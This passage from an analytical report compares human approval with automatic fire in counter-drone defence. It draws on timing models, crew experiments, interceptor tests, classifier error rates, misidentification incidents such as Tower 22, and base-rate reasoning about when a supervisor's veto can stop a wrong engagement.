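In this example, each effector fires about two fewer shots with a group approval than with software, however long the attack lasts. That is a modest loss when there is time for twelve shots, but it leaves none when there is time for only two.

| Change to the example (five effectors) | Time available | Each target approved | One group approval | Software |
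|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Detection at 2 km | 30 s | 3 | 25 | 35 |
| Detection at 1 km | 10 s | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed of 150 m/s | 17 s | 1 | 10 | 20 |

**Late detection** is the best argument for automatic fire. If a hill hides the drones until they are a kilometre away, a person who takes 8 seconds to decide leaves 2 seconds for a shot that needs 4. A commander who expects the attack could permit fire before any drone appears, but then nobody has looked at the particular drones, and US policy treats that as autonomous fire. Earlier detection would also help. In the table, a crew with group approval stops 25 drones if a sensor finds them at 2 kilometres, more than software stops when it first sees them at 1 kilometre. *Modelling performance of uncrewed autonomous system swarms against directed energy weapon systems* (Hock and Weinberg, 2025), a study from Australia's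 defence science organisation, lists timely detection as one of the problems in stopping a swarm. If the ground allows it, adding a mast or a second radar may be better than permitting fire without approval.

Drone speed has a similar effect. At 150 metres per second, about the reported speed of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4, software stops twice as many drones as group approval does.

When friendly drones are also in the air, the group decision takes longer because the operator has to check every track. With twenty tracks at two seconds each, the check takes 40 seconds and leaves time for only two shots per effector. The crew can avoid most of this loss by releasing targets in batches. If the operator approves the first five after 10 seconds and checks the next five while the effectors fire, five effectors can stop all twenty drones by the 44th second, assuming all are hostile. Software could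 do no better against twenty drones. Batches stop helping when each track is ambiguous enough to need the full 8 seconds, because the crew is then back to separate approvals. Software would be faster in that case, but its speed helps only if it labels the ambiguous tracks correctly.

Staggered arrivals often help the defenders. If a drone appears every ten seconds at 3 kilometres, a person can approve each one separately and keep up. If one appears every five seconds, a person approving them separately falls behind, but can instead approve together all those that have appeared since the last decision, usually one or two. No drone then waits more than 16 seconds for approval, which leaves at least 34 seconds to stop it. Staggered arrivals are difficult to handle when each drone appears late, from behind a hill or a row of buildings, because an approval given for an earlier group doesn't cover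 it and there is no time for a new one.

The example also assumes that every shot hits. Suppose only half do, and there is one effector. When an operator approves each target separately, the effector is idle half the time, so it can fire a second shot at the same drone during the gap. On average it would stop just under four drones, compared with five under group approval and six with software. The advantage of software over separate approvals shrinks from seven drones to about two.

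A limited supply of ammunition can remove the advantage of deciding faster. The Phalanx's magazine holds enough for about twenty seconds of firing. If each drone took four seconds of continuous fire, the gun would be empty after five drones, whether a person or a machine had approved the firing.

### How long people take

The 8 seconds in the example is an assumption. The most detailed measurements of air-defence crews in this report come from a 1975 US Army experiment and concern aircraft. Jorgensen and Strub (1979) describe it in *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)*. The experiment used a prototype command van, the AN/TSQ-73, which assigned anti-aircraft missile batteries to targets. Nine soldiers, divided into teams, faced simulated attacks on six consecutive nights. One operator identified each aircraft as friendly or hostile, and another assigned a battery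 to each hostile one. The van's software could make some of these assignments, but the crews made them by hand because the researchers wanted to find the point at which people became overloaded.

Across 383 timed sequences, a crew took an average of 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a battery to it. Identification slowed by about two seconds for each extra aircraft in the wave, and assignment slowed much faster. The operator was already overloaded at eight aircraft, and at sixteen the average assignment took 176 seconds. In larger waves the time fell to about 100 seconds, but crews completed assignments for only about 49 per cent of the hostile aircraft they had identified, compared with about 70 per cent in smaller waves. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the operators had started making quicker but poorer choices.

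In 208 seconds, a drone at 50 metres per second flies more than 10 kilometres. The person was clearly the limit in this experiment, but the 208 seconds shouldn't be applied to a modern drone defence. The operators had to work a sequence of switches for every aircraft, and the times probably include waiting while the crew dealt with other aircraft. Part of the delay came from how the crew worked. When the officer sat at the assignment console and made the assignments himself, rather than standing behind the operators, the average assignment took 92 seconds instead of 131. A more experienced team needed 63 seconds for assignments that took the others 82. The crews also got slower at assignment from night to night, though they got quicker at identification. Jorgensen and Strub thought fatigue might explain this, and a base under attack every night would have the same problem.

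They expected crews to assign weapons by hand until the number of aircraft overwhelmed them, then switch the van to automatic while monitoring it and keeping an override. This is a reasonable case for supervised automatic fire in large attacks. However, the experiment did not compare the crews with the automatic mode, or with a setup where one decision covered several aircraft.

Grigoraș and Mușat, two lecturers at Romania's Land Forces Academy, write in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025) that operators of today's counter-drone systems must analyse each radar track by hand and activate weapons against one target at a time. They say this applies even to Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control, the US Army's system for coordinating short-range air defence. In their view, a swarm can pass through the defences while the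 operator handles targets one by one.

Grigoraș and Mușat present no trial or measured times, so their paper doesn't show how many seconds the manual steps take. They argue that the person limits the speed of the response, and their account of the procedure makes that plausible. Their remedy is more cautious than this complaint suggests. They want people to keep the authority to identify a track as hostile, with help from AI, after which the machine would choose the weapon and carry out the engagement. If the operator can confirm several tracks together, this amounts to group approval. They would consider full autonomy only where the weapon poses minimal risk or the threat is severe. They also claim that the automated stage would be "completely free of human error", which can't be right if a person has confirmed the wrong track.

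In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy draw on trials of several makers' equipment. They estimate that in many dangerous situations an operator has only "a few tens of seconds" to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond, which is close to the 50 seconds in the example.

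Some of the delay Doroftei and colleagues describe comes from the equipment. Sensors update slowly, software takes time to merge their data, and a radar may not pass a track smoothly to a camera. Other delays come from operators who are overloaded, distrust the software or check an ambiguous alert too many times. Good displays reduce both kinds of delay. A single action should point the camera at a selected track, and one panel should show the latest image, the recent flight path and any radio clues. They recommend measuring the time from the first alert to a verified decision. That measurement should replace the assumed 8 seconds. They don't publish any such times, but they say these design changes had a measurable effect.

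They also describe a legal delay that no display can remove. Most EU countries let authorised operators detect drones but allow only the military or specialised police to stop them. An airport operator who recognises a hostile drone in three seconds may still have to call someone else. A faster classifier would let the operator call sooner, but it would not give them the authority to act.

### Supervising many drones at once

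Other experiments test people who supervise their own drones. These offer some evidence about attention, but less about how fast a person can approve a shot at an incoming drone.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a study prepared for Boeing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) gave twelve people control of four simulated attack drones each. Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation in two half-hour sessions, which had different numbers of interruptions. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

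The highest level scored significantly better than only one of the others, and only in the busier session. It wasn't significantly better than the most manual level. The level it beat showed people a forecast of when they would be overloaded, and they tried to rearrange the whole schedule when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. With only three people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence against automation. Its finding about delays is more useful. Most of the waiting happened because people had lost track of what was going on, and quicker approvals would have removed only part of that. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there is a clear upper limit on the number of aircraft one person can supervise. (The most automated level also destroyed more friendly targets, a problem for the supervisor's veto rather than for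 speed.)

That upper limit depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced military operators, found that one person could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when monitoring only their technical condition. Managing the drones' missions and cameras was a separate problem that needed another experiment. The limit of 15 may not hold for an operator who has to judge unknown drones.

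IEEE Spectrum reports a study of swarm commanders for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which the number of robots mattered less than earlier theories had suggested. The commanders most often became overloaded when they had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were ready to launch. This suggests that a base's software should prepare routine responses so that the operator only has to choose one.

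These results don't settle how many hostile drones one person can handle. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots who supervise delivery drones, warns that most experiments in this field are greatly simplified and that their data are inconclusive. Many rely on people's own reports of how busy they felt. Both sides have reason for caution, since officials who say that no human could keep up are also going beyond the measurements.

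### The Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning

In July 2026, American soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tested a drone that automates the last part of an interception. They flew it at Fort Benning, Georgia, for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. The drone, Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V2, has four rotors, weighs less than 20 pounds and destroys other small drones by ramming them. Its automatic target recognition software finds the hostile drone in the camera picture and follows it.

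The operator still has much to do. According to Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026), the Bumblebee can hold its position while the operator tries to lock on to a target. In the first version, soldiers had trouble controlling the speed during the final approach, which Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of the task force called the hardest part for any operator to master. The second version controls the speed automatically, but the operator still has to adjust it slightly.

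A Janes reporter watched several interceptions through the Bumblebee's camera. In one, at low altitude, the software locked on to the target and then lost it. In a handful of others, the interceptor flew close to the target and missed before eventually succeeding. An operator said the software has more trouble recognising a drone against trees than against blue sky. Officials reported marked improvement over nine weeks of testing, but Rowley said the technology was "definitely not there yet". Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) also reports that operators and Army officials wanted more development before production.

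The main limit in these tests was the camera and its recognition software, followed by the interceptor's ability to hit what it had recognised. Nobody reported that a Ranger took too long to decide, and removing the operator's decision would not have helped the Bumblebee find a drone in front of a tree.

These observations are useful but limited. Roaten (2026), in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*, describes the three weeks of testing as the first formal assessment of the aircraft. Neither Janes nor the Army's own account, Scher (2026), in *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, gives the number of attempts or a hit rate. The Army account quotes the task force's director calling the Bumblebee "reliable", but Rowley's description fits the misses better than that word does. According to Biesecker (2026), in *Interview with Lt.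 Col. Adam Scher*, the company's engineers took part alongside the Rangers and the officials, and used the event to keep improving the software. This is a sensible way to develop a weapon, but it means the assessment was not independent.

The operators' experience also makes the results hard to generalise. Rowley said that using experienced operators let the assessment focus on the automation. He wanted novices to operate the Bumblebee in the next assessment, because its main benefit is that it doesn't need an expert pilot. If novices can use it well, a base can put more interceptors in the air at once while a person still chooses each target. This would stop more drones, as extra operators do in the worked example.

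The Bumblebee's use in combat doesn't supply the missing evidence of its performance. The first version was deployed in the war against Iran with what an acquisition officer called a limited ability to attack other aircraft. Calibre Defence's *Bumblebee drone to bolster US counter-UAS capabilities* notes that what appear to be the same drones have been used in Ukraine for very different purposes. The size of the Pentagon's contract doesn't prove performance either. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $500 million in May 2026, before the formal assessment, and had placed no orders under it by 8 July. The agreement also covers Merops, another interceptor drone. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) describes how the Army turned Merops into an established procurement programme in only 142 days, but that speed isn't evidence of how often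 Merops hits its targets.

### Interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience with interceptor drones, but the claims about its 95 per cent automated interceptor come from the defence minister. Syrskyi's count of Russian drones destroyed in May 2026 covers interceptors of every kind, so it can't be used to measure what automation contributed. Without the number of launches, it is also little help in judging reliability.

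By that count, people taking 8 seconds per target would need about fifteen minutes in total to approve an average day's targets across the whole country. Approval can therefore become a bottleneck only when many drones reach one crew at the same time.

An interceptor also takes much longer per target than the 4-second shot in the example. If it needs two minutes to reach a Shahed (an illustrative figure), an 8-second decision adds about 7 per cent to that time. The defence is more likely to run short of interceptors, people to fly them, or sensors with enough range to allow a timely launch than of time for a human decision.

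People may be the scarcest of these resources. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. It reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission alone. An interceptor may need a smaller crew than a strike drone, but even with two people for each interceptor, a defence will run out of crews long before the time taken by human decisions becomes the limit.

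George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes an American project that tries to solve this. Nowzari, one of its researchers, says that having a pilot for every robot defeats the purpose, and he wants one or two people to manage hundreds. The project's software would interpret data and suggest tasks to them. The project has not yet achieved this, but it addresses the right shortage. People would no longer spend minutes flying each drone and would only make the decision, which takes seconds.

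### Guns and lasers

Guns leave less time for a human decision than interceptors do because they can't engage a drone until it is close. Watling and Bronk independently observed a remotely operated machine gun, and the problem it overcame was aiming. We can't tell from one success how such a gun would perform against ten drones.

An extreme case is an automatic turret that the US Army has tested on a self-driving pickup truck. According to Tom's Hardware's *Self-driving Ford F-250 truck*, it is designed to shoot fast drones with a shotgun from 10 to 100 metres away. That range is a design figure, not a test result. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers the 90 metres between those limits in 1.8 seconds, so a person who first sees it at 100 metres can't approve the shot in time.

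The person could still approve the shot earlier. If another sensor detects the drone at 600 metres, the drone takes ten seconds to come within the shotgun's range, which is enough time for one 8-second decision on it or on a small group. The turret would then fire by itself, but only at the tracks the person had approved. This works if the system can follow each drone without a break from 600 metres down to 100. Even with early approval, the turret has less than two seconds to fire at each drone, so its short range would severely limit it against a group that arrived together.

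Lasers have a longer reach, but an operator takes a long time to aim one by hand, especially against a swarm. The U.S. Navy describes research at its Naval Postgraduate School on software that classifies the drone, works out which way it is pointing, picks a spot to burn and keeps the beam there. The person is the limit here too, but the delay is in the aiming. The Navy could automate all of those steps and still have somebody approve the targets before the laser fires.

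## How often machines misidentify what they track

Real software sometimes labels a bird as a drone or misses a drone, unlike the software in the worked example, which decided in half a second and was always right. The error rate of real software matters to the argument's ninth premise because a person can prevent only the wrong engagements that the machine would otherwise make.

A classifier can miss a hostile drone or flag something harmless, such as a bird. Most classifiers give each object a score, and engineers set the minimum score that triggers an alarm. If they lower this threshold, the system misses fewer drones but flags more birds. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

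Whether an object is a drone and whether it is hostile are separate questions. Sensors can measure features that help answer the first, such as the object's shape, but no sensor measures who owns the object or what the owner intends.

### Telling drones from everything else

Radar can confuse birds with small drones because the two can reflect similar amounts of energy and fly similarly. A drone's propellers distinguish it from a bird. When a blade tip moves towards the radar at speed *u*, it raises the frequency of the echo by 2*u*/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength, and half a turn later it lowers the frequency by as much. The frequency of a drone's echo therefore rises and falls rapidly, while a bird's wingbeat changes it much more slowly. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), a survey of how mobile-phone networks could double as radar, concludes that this "micro-Doppler"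 signature makes reliable classification possible if the radar can resolve such fine differences.

*Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports a test of this type of radar in a city. With a clear line of sight, the detection rate for five drone models ranged from 60 per cent, for a small one with plastic propellers, to 97 per cent. Three of the models were also flown out of direct sight, which lowered their rates by only two to four percentage points, so the drone model mattered more than the obstruction. The final classifier identified 87 per cent of the drones, 81 per cent of its drone alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 86 per cent. If the only categories were drone and not drone, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the non-drone samples.

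A radio-frequency sensor can mistake a controller without a drone for a drone, but it can't mistake a bird for one because birds don't transmit. For *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) recorded three commercial drones linked to their controllers, the controllers alone, and background radio noise. With eight seconds of signal, their classifier separated linked drones from background noise with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two groups) of 99.2 per cent. But it also confirmed a drone in 30 of the 60 scans in which only a controller was on.

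Sixty scans is a small sample, but an error in half of them is hard to put down to chance. The detector would have looked nearly perfect if Upadhyay and colleagues had left those scans out, as they report that earlier studies usually did. They then added such scans to its training and allowed it to defer its answer. Machines also need time, and the eight seconds of listening is as long as a person takes to decide in the worked example.

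Cameras easily confuse birds with drones at long range or in poor visibility, according to *SimD3* (2026). The paper describes a set of computer-generated training images that includes eight kinds of bird.

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) measured how much accuracy cameras lose when conditions change, in *Beyond Clear Skies*. They trained seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, on about 140,000 computer-generated pictures and 7,800 real ones. The detectors missed about 10 per cent of the drones in test pictures from the same collection as the real training pictures, 46 to 49 per cent in a second collection with more distant drones in summer and winter, and at least 61 per cent in a third where most of the drones were small. Distance probably explains much of the loss, since a drone only a few pixels wide has few recognisable features.

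Lenhard and colleagues simulated the same scenes in clear and bad weather to isolate the effect of weather. Snow raised the miss rate by about 16 percentage points and fog by about 13, while the share of false alarms hardly changed. The additional misses are worrying for a base that relies on cameras, but the steady share of false alarms is somewhat reassuring about the risk of shooting at the wrong target. However, every simulated picture contained a drone, so the test is poor evidence of how often the detectors would raise an alarm when no drone was present.

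The remedies they tried only partly helped. Training on bad-weather pictures reduced misses by 4.4 percentage points on the familiar collection but barely changed them on the second. They also ran a detector designed for drones in cities on overlapping tiles of each picture, which preserved more detail in small drones. This cut misses among the smallest drones from 74 to 43 per cent but raised the share of alarms that were false from 24 to 43 per cent.

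These camera figures are for single pictures, but a defence system takes hundreds as a drone approaches. If the detector had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing the drone in each picture, it would miss the drone in ten pictures in a row about once in a thousand times. But the chances aren't independent, because fog that hides a drone in one picture will hide it in the next. The miss rate over a whole approach is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest, by an amount that depends on how long the bad conditions last.

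### Why published accuracy can mislead

Some published accuracy figures are too high because of how researchers divide their data. Public collections of drone radio signals often consist of a few long recordings, each cut into many short segments. If segments of one recording end up in both the training set and the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising that recording's background noise, even if it has learned little about drones.

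*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) calculates how far a test can overstate a classifier's accuracy. When there are few recordings compared with the number of signal features the classifier can use, it can memorise every recording, and its measured accuracy approaches 100 per cent whatever its true accuracy. If it would be right 60 per cent of the time on new recordings, the test overstates its accuracy by up to 40 points. The paper checks this on a public dataset by holding back whole recordings for the test. It warns that a detector advertised as 99 per cent accurate might do little better than chance in a new place.

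A classifier can also fail on a type of drone that was missing from its training. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) describes a hypothetical security authority that buys a radar detector trained on fixed-wing drones, gets good results with it, and then misses an attack by drones with rotors. The mistake is plausible because the authority had only ever faced fixed-wing drones, so it had no warning from experience.

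Letting a weapon fire automatically when its uncertainty is low, and referring other cases to a person, works only if the uncertainty measure is a good guide to errors. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested a measure that is supposed to rise when a classifier has little evidence for its answer. Among confident detections, the ones a weapon would act on, the measure was no better at finding errors than the classifier's ordinary score. It seemed to work over all detections, but mostly because it picked out easy errors that already had low scores. Another measure may do better, but a buyer should ask to see it tested specifically on confident errors.

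### Whose drone is it?

Even when a machine correctly recognises a drone, defenders need more information to judge whether the drone is hostile. They need to know which friendly flights are due, whether the drone answers an identification signal, who is allowed to fly there, and roughly what it is doing. Most of this information comes from messages and rules, so a better camera can't supply it if a message fails to arrive.

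That seems to be what went wrong near Fort Hancock, Texas, in February 2026, when the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency. *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) dates the shootdown to 25 February. The agencies involved admitted in a joint statement that the military had stopped a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, and members of Congress said it was CBP's, according to *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* (Daily Herald) reports that a Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said CBP had not told the military it was flying there.

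The object was a drone, so even a perfect drone classifier would not have prevented the mistake. The reports describe troops who suspected a threat and fired, and do not mention a machine making the decision.

In July, South Korea's army mistook an American reconnaissance drone near the North Korean border for a hostile one, prepared artillery to shoot it down and evacuated residents. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Korea Płd.: Mobilizacja artylerii przez błąd. Wzięli dron USA za cel wroga*, which cites the Yonhap news agency, the Americans had given notice of their flights, but the notice never reached the units at the front. In February 2024, a German frigate mistakenly fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but both missed, according to Sprenger's *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024).

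An earlier Texas case, near El Paso, is less certain. In early February, CBP used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon against what it believed was a drug cartel's drone. An unnamed US official told NPR that the target now appeared to be a shiny party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). Several sources told CBS News that the laser had brought down at least one balloon (*Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*), but the Los Angeles Times reported that nothing was hit. The administration publicly blamed cartel drones.

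The object was most likely a balloon, as officials told several news organisations, but the government has not confirmed this. If it was a balloon, the operators were wrong on the first question, whether the object was a drone, as well as on the second. CBP staff trained by the military were using the laser. The public doesn't know how its software had labelled the object, so the case can't be counted as either a success or a failure of machine identification.

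In August the military used a laser against three more drones, this time in the Rio Grande Valley. There was no dispute about what they were. According to KEDT's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026), Mexico's defence ministry called them commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, while US Northern Command called them hostile. Both descriptions can be true, because the military judged the drones hostile "based on their use" to support activities that threatened American personnel, according to its announcement, published by DVIDS. A smuggler's quadcopter and a hobbyist's can be the same model, and a classifier trained on pictures would give them the same label.

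As far as anyone has reported, people made all the errors in these cases. Soldiers can also badly misjudge the type of aircraft. In October 2026 the Danish army said it could not rule out that an airliner was passing when troops fired at a supposed drone the year before, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*. This gives some support to Emil Michael's point that machines should be compared with real crews. But it doesn't show that machines would have done better, because people still make most of these decisions and so have had more chances to make mistakes. A fair comparison would give a crew and a classifier the same tracks and messages.

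### Four minutes at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone attacked Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, while most of its 350 troops were in bed. Stars and Stripes (2025) carries a Washington Post account of the Army's investigation. Just after 4 a.m. the base received a report that local militias had discussed a drone attack online. At 5:30 the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or told the troops to take cover. Four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 70 people.

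According to the investigation, the radar picked up an object, and the crew remembered two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. The American drone seems mainly to have distracted them. The investigation doesn't support the two explanations given at first. PBS NewsHour's *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024) reported that the defenders might have confused the enemy drone with the American one, and Watling and Bronk also say that they assumed it was friendly. Another early account, which UAS Vision reposted, was that it had flown too low for anyone to detect. The Army withheld more than half of its report, so the public account is incomplete.

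People made the decisive mistake, but their equipment was little help. The radars did not classify objects as drones or anything else. Army commanders had turned down requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down, so the base had only electronic defences meant to disable or divert them. Investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training and confusion about who was responsible for what.

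Automatic identification might well have saved lives here by raising an alarm. A "possible drone" label could have drawn the crew's attention away from the landing, and four minutes' warning would have given many of the troops time to reach a bunker. Permission to fire without approval would have helped much less, because there was no gun or laser to fire and a person would have needed only seconds of those four minutes to approve a shot. A gun that fired at anything unidentified would also have needed a reliable way to avoid hitting the American drone that was coming in to land.

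A base can accept many more errors from a classifier that sounds a siren than from one that fires a gun, because a false alarm disturbs the troops' sleep but does not harm whatever set it off. The base can therefore use one classifier with two thresholds, a low one for sounding the siren and a high one for firing. If the siren goes off every night, though, people will stop responding to it.

### The same classifier on two different days

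How far defenders can trust an alarm depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects. With *H* hostile drones and *N* harmless objects in the air, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.95*H* / (0.95*H* + 0.02*N*)

On an ordinary day there are 5 hostile drones among 1,000 tracks. In a raid there are 100 among 110.

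| | Ordinary day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 995 | 10 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 4.75 | 95 |
| False alarms, on average | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 99.8% |
| Hostile drones missed, on average | 0.25 | 5 |

The classifier works equally well in both columns. On the ordinary day, about four in five of its alarms are false because there are nearly a thousand harmless objects it could misidentify, compared with only ten during the raid.

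For 99 per cent of the alarms on the ordinary day to be right, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless object in 20,000, instead of one in 50. None of the tests described above shows an error rate anywhere near that low. During the raid, more than 99 per cent of the alarms would still be right even if fog cut the classifier's detection rate to 50 per cent, but half the drones would arrive without triggering an alarm.

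Michael's sleeping base corresponds to the raid in the second column. If hundreds of drones are attacking and few friendly aircraft are flying, almost everything the laser is directed to shoot will be hostile. An airport has the first column's problem nearly every day, and some of the harmless objects there are passenger aircraft. The same laser with the same software can be fit for use at the base during the raid but not at the airport. A single error rate for all places therefore can't answer Amodei's objection that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

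Drone traffic at the American border is closer to that of an ordinary day than a raid. Officials told Congress that more than 27,000 drones had come within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to an Associated Press report carried by Audacy. That is nearly 150 a day, not counting birds or balloons. The military's laser in the Rio Grande Valley brought down 11 drones in about ten days, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026) and AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. The laser covers only part of the border, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but at about one drone a day, a crew has time to check each target with other agencies.

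### Who decides that a raid has begun

A single radar track doesn't show which column applies, so somebody has to decide from intelligence, warnings from other bases or the number of objects on the screen. At Tower 22 the intelligence arrived about 90 minutes before the attack, and the second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". A rule written in advance could have required them, for example, to investigate every unknown object at once after such a warning.

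Software could also declare a raid by itself, for instance when it counts fifty drones, but its errors may come all at once. The example treats false alarms as independent, but if the software mistakes one gull for a drone, it may mistake the whole flock. If the system that mistook a squadron's radios for drones in the 2024 exercise had been able to switch itself to automatic fire when it counted enough drones, the same error could also have authorised it to fire. Requiring a second sign of a raid that doesn't depend on the same sensor, such as a report from another base, would be safer.

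In the United States, it is often unclear who may decide to disable a drone. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the department write a single drone defence policy with clear roles and authorities (Military Times, 2026). A series of wargames had also shown that the rules for disabling drones varied among the roughly 500 domestic bases.

The law sets a higher bar at a civilian airport. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice may use counter-drone technology there if, for example, a drone poses a credible threat and the homeland security secretary or the attorney general designates the airport for an emergency response. A cabinet member can't make that designation in the 50 seconds of the worked example. An airport's defences therefore have to be set up for an ordinary day unless someone has decided otherwise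 beforehand. This is a suitable default because most alarms at an airport will be false.

### A missed drone against a wrong shot

How sure must defenders be before they fire? Let *p* be the chance that an object is hostile. If they hold fire and it is hostile, it does harm *h*. If they fire and it is harmless, the shot does harm *w*. Assuming that every shot hits, firing is the better choice when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which means when

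*p* > *w* / (*w* + *h*)

If a wrong shot does as much harm as an attack, defenders need to be more than 50 per cent sure before firing. An alarm during the raid easily meets that threshold, but one on the ordinary day, at 19 per cent, does not. If a wrong shot does only a tenth as much harm as an attack, because it would just destroy a hobbyist's drone, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent and even the ordinary-day alarm meets it. If a wrong shot does a hundred times as much harm, because the object may have people on board, defenders need to be 99 per cent sure.

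A wrong shot can cause wide disruption even when the target is worthless. After CBP fired the laser near El Paso at what may have been a balloon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace, ordered a ten-day halt to flights at the city's airport. Shepardson reports that a Homeland Security agency had used the laser before a safety review was complete, and that the FAA lifted the order after about eight hours when the White House intervened. Some airlines canceled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people.

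Safety work has since made a mistake less likely to hurt someone, though it has not made the classifier any better at recognising drones. In March, evaluators from several agencies tested the laser's automatic safety system and fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 to see what the beam would do to an airliner, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The FAA then approved the lasers and agreed procedures for coordinating their use, AVweb reports. Regular contact between the agencies could also prevent another case like Fort Hancock.

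The figure of 99.8 per cent can make the risk during a raid look smaller than it is. Suppose all ten harmless objects are friendly helicopters. The classifier flags each with a probability of 2 per cent, so it flags at least one in nearly one raid in five. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many more drones automatic fire would stop. In the worked example with five effectors, automatic fire stopped ten more drones than firing after one group approval, so *L*, the number of extra drones that get through when approval is required, is 10. *W*, the number of extra wrong shots without approval, is at most 0.2, even if the person would have caught every error. Firing without approval is then the better choice unless a wrong shot does more than 50 times as much harm as a drone that gets through.

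Losing a helicopter and its crew is easily more than 50 times as bad as having a small quadcopter damage a parked truck, but probably not more than 50 times as bad as a strike like the one on Tower 22. The benefit of automatic fire also depends on the size of the raid. Against twenty drones, the crew that approved targets in batches stopped all of them, so *L* was zero and automatic fire had no benefit to justify the risk to the helicopters.

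The base can also reduce *W* without changing the software, by keeping its helicopters on the ground during a raid or sending them through a corridor where the laser is blocked from firing. Hill did something similar in 1944 when he ordered friendly aircraft to stay above the guns. With no friendly aircraft in range, the false alarms would be birds and balloons. But someone has to give the order before the drones arrive, and a helicopter already in the air needs time to land.

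## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong engagement

Armed forces that let a weapon fire by itself usually have someone watching who can stop it. If that person stopped nearly every wrong engagement, automatic fire would save time at little extra risk, and *W*, the number of wrong engagements that only prior approval prevents, would be close to zero.

### What a veto requires

Suppose the base's laser mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone. To save the helicopter, the supervisor must notice which target the laser has chosen, understand that the choice is wrong, decide to overrule the software, and press the stop button before the beam does serious damage. If he manages each step nine times in ten, he stops about 66 per cent of wrong shots (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If he manages each step eight times in ten, he stops about 41 per cent.

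The supervisor must also do all this after the software displays its choice and before it is too late to call off the shot. In the worked example with five effectors, software attacks 60 drones in 48 seconds, so a lone supervisor has an average of 0.8 seconds per drone. If he needs two seconds to check a track, he can check only 24 of the 60. So when an attack is too fast for a person to approve each target, he also can't check each one in time to object.

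Designers could make the software display its targets and wait eight seconds before firing. The supervisor would then have as long to object as the operator in the example has to approve the group, but the defence would lose the same eight seconds. The two arrangements would differ only when the person does nothing, because the laser would then fire under a veto but not under an approval requirement.

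A long list of targets gives the supervisor more time to check the later ones. With one effector, the tenth drone on the list waits about 36 seconds for its shot, which is plenty of time to check it, but the supervisor has almost no time to check the first. The type of effector also affects whether the supervisor can stop a wrong engagement. A laser takes seconds to burn through its target, so switching it off partway may still save the aircraft, but nobody can call back a shell once it is fired.

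### The shrinking role of the operator

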